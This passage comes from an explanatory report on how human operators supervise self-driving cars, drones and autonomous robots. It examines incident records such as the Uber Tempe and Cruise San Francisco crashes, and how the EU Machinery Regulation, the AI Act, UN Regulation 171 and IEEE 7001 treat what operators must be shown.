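| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately "vehicle" and "other" | Kept going |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned a path around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Registered the danger but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Began to slow and sounded an alarm |

The sensors therefore detected her in plenty of time. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking to prevent needless emergency stops, and relied on the operator to step in.

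A perception display would have shown an object in roughly the right place for more than five seconds, with a label that kept changing. An operator might have read the changing label as a warning or as ordinary flicker. A plan display would have been clearer, because for about four of those seconds the planned path ran straight ahead while the pedestrian walked towards it.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph. Under hard braking on a dry road, it would have needed roughly 24 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.2 seconds at that speed. The alarm sounded one second after the last moment when braking could have stopped it in time.

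The operator could have acted earlier without any display, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safeguards against complacency as a contributing factor. Uber had earlier reduced its crews from two people to one. The remaining operator was expected to watch diagnostic messages on a screen and tag events there, so her assigned duties also required her to look away from the road.

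A better screen probably wouldn't have helped here, because the operator was already looking away. An alarm three seconds earlier might have saved Herzberg's life. The software could have raised one if its designers had programmed it to warn the operator when it kept reclassifying an object close to the car's path.

### San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

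Cruise and its parent company, General Motors, commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The car had detected the pedestrian before the collision but then lost track of her. Her legs were visible to one of its side cameras while she was under the car, but the software did not identify them as a person. It also wrongly registered the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to get out of traffic after a minor side impact, so it pulled over.

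No remote helper took part in that decision. The car sent no request for permission to move, and the dragging was over within seconds. A few minutes later, the car sent staff a short video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. For a while, even the people investigating the crash had a perception record that left out the most important action.

A message such as "side impact, pulling over" next to live video could have exposed the mistake, but only to someone already watching who could stop the car almost at once. A rule that the car must stay where it is after hitting a person would need no display. Cruise's recall the following month changed the software so that cars would stay still after more kinds of collision.

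In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a parked vehicle, and a Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car came to rest in its lane almost immediately. A remote helper called 911 and, a few minutes later, directed the car to the kerb. That left time for a person to look at the scene before the car moved, so even a plain perception display could have been useful. The NTSB's account does not describe what the helper checked.

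### Drivers beside Tesla's screen

Far more people supervise a Tesla than have ever supervised a robotaxi. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system. The car's central screen shows nearby vehicles, people, lane markings and the car's planned path, so it is both a perception display and a plan display.

In early 2024, Tesla announced in its release notes that a single end-to-end neural network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code for city streets. No reliable public source establishes whether that network uses the objects shown on the screen to drive. If a different part of the software draws them, leaving one out may be harmless.

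Crash records give some idea of how well the supervision works, though mostly for Tesla's older Autopilot system. When NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it classified 467 crashes. In 211 of them, or 45%, the front of the car hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The screen of detected objects did not prevent these crashes, but the summary does not reconstruct what the drivers' screens displayed, so we can't tell whether the displays were wrong, unclear or ignored.

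Drivers' accounts suggest that many had stopped watching. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 users for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*. Drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot over time, letting their minds wander, hanging weights on the wheel to defeat the hands-on check, or even falling asleep. But the test version of Full Self-Driving made so many mistakes that drivers found supervising it stressful and stayed ready to intervene.

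These were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the proportions may not be typical. But the contrast matches Endsley's automation conundrum. Drivers watched most closely when the system was at its worst, and they may look at the same screen much less as the system improves. That makes it harder to learn from early experience which display works.

### A drone over Arizona

Comparable public records for warehouse robots, or for robot arms run by VLAs, are hard to find. In an older case, from April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B drone near Nogales, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the pilot's console froze and he switched to a second one beside it. A lever on the second console that had been adjusting the camera became the engine control as soon as he took over, and it was in the position that cut off the fuel.

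The pilot could tell that the drone was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground transmitter, expecting the drone to follow its programmed response to a lost signal and climb to a safe altitude. With no engine power, it kept descending and crashed. The NTSB blamed the pilot for skipping a checklist that required him to match the levers before switching consoles, and cited repeated, unresolved console failures.

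The drone's camera could have worked perfectly without revealing the fault, which was in the machine and its controls. Showing the planned path would not have revealed it either, because the programmed climb was sound but the drone had no power to carry it out. The pilot needed a plain message that the fuel was off. Similarly, in the kitchen robot experiments, explanations helped people most with internal faults that the pictures could not show.

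### How far an incident record can be taken

A single well-documented incident can prove that a system can fail in a particular way, no matter how many other trips are safe. In the Austin case, a car stopped correctly for a school bus, got a wrong answer from a person and acted on it. In the Tempe case, the software detected a person for five seconds without braking, which shows that detection does not guarantee a response.

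It is much harder to estimate how often Waymo's cars illegally pass school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports Waymo's claim that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country. The known violations come largely from two school districts, and those in Austin come from cameras mounted on the buses. Dividing the known violations by the national number of encounters would give a falsely low rate, because the count leaves out violations in other cities. Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin, but the comparison means little without the number of times each group met a stopped bus.

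The helpers' error rate is even harder to determine. If they got one question about school buses wrong in the week of the Austin incident, their error rate was 0.1% if they answered 1,000 such questions that week, but 10% if they answered ten. The public record doesn't show how many they answered. It also mostly omits successful interventions, since a helper who correctly answers "Yes" prompts no citation or investigation.

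An incident also cannot show what a different display would have done. In Tempe, a display showing the car's path running through the pedestrian could have helped only if the operator was looking at the screen. The simulator experiments give some evidence about how drivers respond to such a path, but those drivers expected to be tested. There is no comparable evidence for remote helpers.

The companies could fairly easily test whether telling helpers what the car will do after each answer changes their error rate. Waymo logs every interaction between a helper and a car, and already trains helpers on playback of real events. May Mobility records its helpers' screens. A company could replay old requests to its helpers and vary only the prompt, showing "is this a school bus with active signals?" half the time and what the car will do after each answer the other half. If the first prompt produced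 errors in 1% of answers and the second in 0.5%, about 4,700 answers to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a hundred helpers, each would answer 94 questions, which would take about a quarter of an hour at ten seconds a question.

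## What laws and standards require operators to be shown

The clearest legal requirement for machines to explain their actions is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including warehouse robots but not cars. It requires certain autonomous machines to communicate their planned actions to operators, such as what the machine "is going to do and why", so showing boxes around detected objects would not be enough.

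Manufacturers do not have to comply with the new rules yet. The main provisions replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to Murphy's *Machine head* (2026). Heute's *Mähroboter*, a news story about robot lawnmowers, reports that the rules cover only machines that reach the market from that date, so robots already in use are exempt.

### Planned actions under the Machinery Regulation

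The requirement applies only "where relevant" to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", a phrase missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A robot that keeps learning while in use would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether a VLA would if its developer trained it once and then froze it. A robot with a hand-written planner probably wouldn't, even though its planned path is the easiest to display.

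The requirement is also in a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, not to help them catch faults. The regulation uses "operator" for someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine, and a separate term, "supervisor", for the person who oversees an autonomous mobile machine. Someone who can stop a robot remotely is arguably operating it, but a manufacturer could disagree.

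The provision requires the explanation to be comprehensible, but does not require it to be faithful. If the hypothetical robot writes "slowing for the worker" when it is slowing for the end of the aisle, an inspector applying only this provision could conclude that the robot had communicated both what it would do and why.

The maker of a VLA that produces no plan may not have to display one. The regulation accepts that some objectives may be impossible to meet given the state of the art, in which case the machine must come as close as possible. For a model like π0.5, that might mean drawing the few movements it has already computed.

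### Supervising a mobile robot from a distance

Under a separate provision, remote supervisors of autonomous mobile machines may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may take these actions only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

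The supervisor must receive two kinds of information:

- The first is a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning in its area.
- The second is an alert to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, "present or impending", that requires the supervisor to step in.

Live video and a map showing the robot's position would probably satisfy the first. Its wording about a complete view of a robot's operation more naturally refers to the robot's current state, though a strict reader might argue that it includes where the robot is about to go.

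The second duty is more demanding. To warn of an impending collision, software has to compare the robot's predicted path with its surroundings, even if the supervisor never sees the prediction. Software also can't raise an alert about its own silent failure, as the Waymo recall showed, so a manufacturer that took this duty literally would need an independent check.

The regulation relies little on the supervisor's attention. It defines supervision as "non permanent" and requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. A mobile robot must work inside a guarded zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. Its control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. These rules are consistent with Endsley's automation conundrum.

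A plan display could still help when the supervisor restarts a robot. Suppose the warehouse robot has stopped for a worker, and the supervisor sees on the video that he has stepped to one side. The rule on remote starting requires a view of the area, but not a display of the robot's planned path. If that path curves to the worker's side, the supervisor will find out only after starting the robot.

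The regulation also requires self-evolving machines to be able to record data on the safety-related decisions made by their software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. This record could help show whether a stated reason was true. But it exists only so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so it does not help an operator during a shift.

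Official guidance from the European Commission may settle some of these questions, though it will not be legally binding. According to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, a safety software company, the Commission has released chapters on four topics, including vibration and seat restraints. When IBF updated its page on 11 November 2026, an editorial group was still finalising the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

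### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is a general rule on human oversight, and it will apply directly to neither warehouse robots nor cars. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

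- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly, for instance with the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

None of these abilities requires a particular display. What the third requires depends on what counts as a robot's output. If the output is the list of detected objects, boxes show it directly. If it is the robot's movement, operators need to know what the robot is doing, and perhaps what it will do next, to interpret it. The first ability also seems to require more than boxes, because operators can't recognise unexpected performance without knowing what to expect, though a company could say that its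 training course covers that.

A company might also offer an attention map as an interpretation tool, and the grocery tests with π0.5 show why that is dangerous. Article 14 requires only that people be able to remain aware of over-reliance, so a warning in the training material might satisfy it.

#### Which robots it reaches, and when

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the AI Act's scope and dates. The Act lists product laws in two groups. For products in Section A, the rules on high-risk systems apply directly. For those in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and Article 14 is not one of them. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B, and the new regulation moved machinery there too.

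Article 14 can still apply to surgical robots, because medical devices remain in Section A. It can also apply to robots through the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. That list includes some kinds of biometric identification, so a security robot that recognises faces could be covered.

The rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. A hospital could therefore buy a surgical robot in 2029 whose maker never had to comply with Article 14.

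The Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 14, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation objects to this arrangement in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, published by Social Europe. Its example is a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency braking fails to recognise a colleague, gives the driver no explanation and leaves no record from which to find the cause.

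The Machinery Regulation's rules on what operators must be told cover a system's next action, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not mention. The confederation argues that the Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's obligations. That may be right for matters such as data governance, but not for what operators must be told. The Commission's task is to add requirements, so the provision on planned actions should remain.

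### Manoeuvres under UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN body UNECE, covers cars at Level 2. Some countries, though not the United States, use it to approve driver assistance systems. Its general principle is that the system must give the driver "sufficient information" to supervise its assistance. UNECE shares Endsley's concern that people watch a better system less closely, so cars must monitor the driver's hands or eyes, give warnings and eventually stop if the driver does not respond. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring equipment can't directly detect a wandering mind.

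How much a driver needs to be shown depends partly on what the car may do on its own. Suppose a car is following a slow lorry. A box around the lorry shows that the car has detected it, but not whether the car will stay behind it or pull out. This doesn't matter much if only the driver can start a lane change, but if the car can start one itself, the driver needs to know before it moves sideways.

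The regulation defines a lane change as starting when the direction indicators come on and continuing through the sideways movement. The flashing indicator is in effect a very crude plan display, showing the direction but not the path, speed or reason. When a manoeuvre needs the driver's confirmation, the car must also communicate the proposed manoeuvre, because the driver can't confirm a lane change without knowing about it. Manoeuvres that the system starts have no confirmation step, so the driver has to rely on the notice alone.

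Drivers need early notice of what the car is about to do because they may have to stop it from making an illegal manoeuvre, such as a prohibited turn. The regulation requires a car to be designed to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres that it starts, but UNECE accepts that this may not be fully achievable in every country and expects the driver's involvement to make up for any shortfall.

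The rules on system-initiated manoeuvres have changed since the original version of the regulation took effect on 22 September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists a first series of amendments as adopted. These amendments provide for system-initiated manoeuvres and let some systems skip requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. The page also lists an adopted change that removed references to system-initiated manoeuvres to prevent misreading. That change presumably applies to the original version, so only the amended version would cover these manoeuvres.

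In 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a second series. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative welcomed its improvements to driver monitoring but worried that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring assistance too close to automated driving. The worry seems reasonable, since each extension gives drivers less to do but leaves them responsible for the outcome.

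### IEEE 7001 and explanations on request

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers autonomous systems from care robots to software that recommends diagnoses. AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* (2022) gives its publication date as 4 March 2022. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* explains that the standard sets five levels of transparency for each stakeholder group, and that users need a simple way to understand what a system is doing and why.

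*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the lowest two levels call for documentation and training material. At the third level, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done, and at the fourth, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. The fifth calls for continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs.

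The third level suits a technician and the fourth suits an operator preparing for a shift, but only the fifth could help someone trying to prevent a collision. A manufacturer can choose a lower level, so a claim to follow IEEE 7001 means little unless the manufacturer also gives the level and the group it applies to.

### Remote assistance in the United States

Rules can also require less than a perception display. The regulations California adopted in 2018 for testing cars with no driver on board required a link that gave a remote operator the vehicle's location and status. A dot on a map and a status message could satisfy that requirement. The regulations also required two-way communication with any passengers. California proposed replacement rules in 2025.

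### Where boxes alone might comply

The table compares what each of the main provisions requires. "Open" means that the wording leaves the content to the manufacturer.

| Provision | Perception | Planned action | Reasons | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Open | Open | Interpretation tools, as an example | Starts December 2027 or August 2028; does not apply directly to cars or machinery |
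| UN Regulation 171, general principle | Open | Open; a proposal where the driver must confirm | Open | In force since 2024, with later amendments |
| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | Not mentioned | Yes, where relevant | Yes, where relevant | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, remote supervision | View of the machine and its area | Alerts to impending danger | Not mentioned | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
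| IEEE 7001, users | Open | At higher levels | On request at higher levels | Voluntary |

A company that showed its operators only video and boxes would have its strongest argument for compliance under Article 14, provided it also supplied training and a stop button. It could make a similar argument under the general principle of UN Regulation 171, at least for a car that starts no manoeuvres by itself. For remote supervision of a mobile robot, it would need to add alerts. It would fail the requirement to show planned actions wherever that applied.

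These requirements show what regulators expect but not what works. EU lawmakers adopted the Machinery Regulation in June 2023, before most of the tests of VLAs and their stated reasons, and a duty to explain "why" is not evidence that operators shown a robot's reasons catch more faults than operators shown its path. Article 14 and the machinery provisions also don't set a minimum share of faults that operators must catch, a limit on needless stops or a time within which operators must act, so a manufacturer could supply everything required and still have operators who miss most faults.

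Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". This may be the most useful requirement for a regulator, because a manufacturer can test whether its system meets it. The manufacturer could stage faults without warning operators, using the display it intends to sell, and count how many faults they stop in time.
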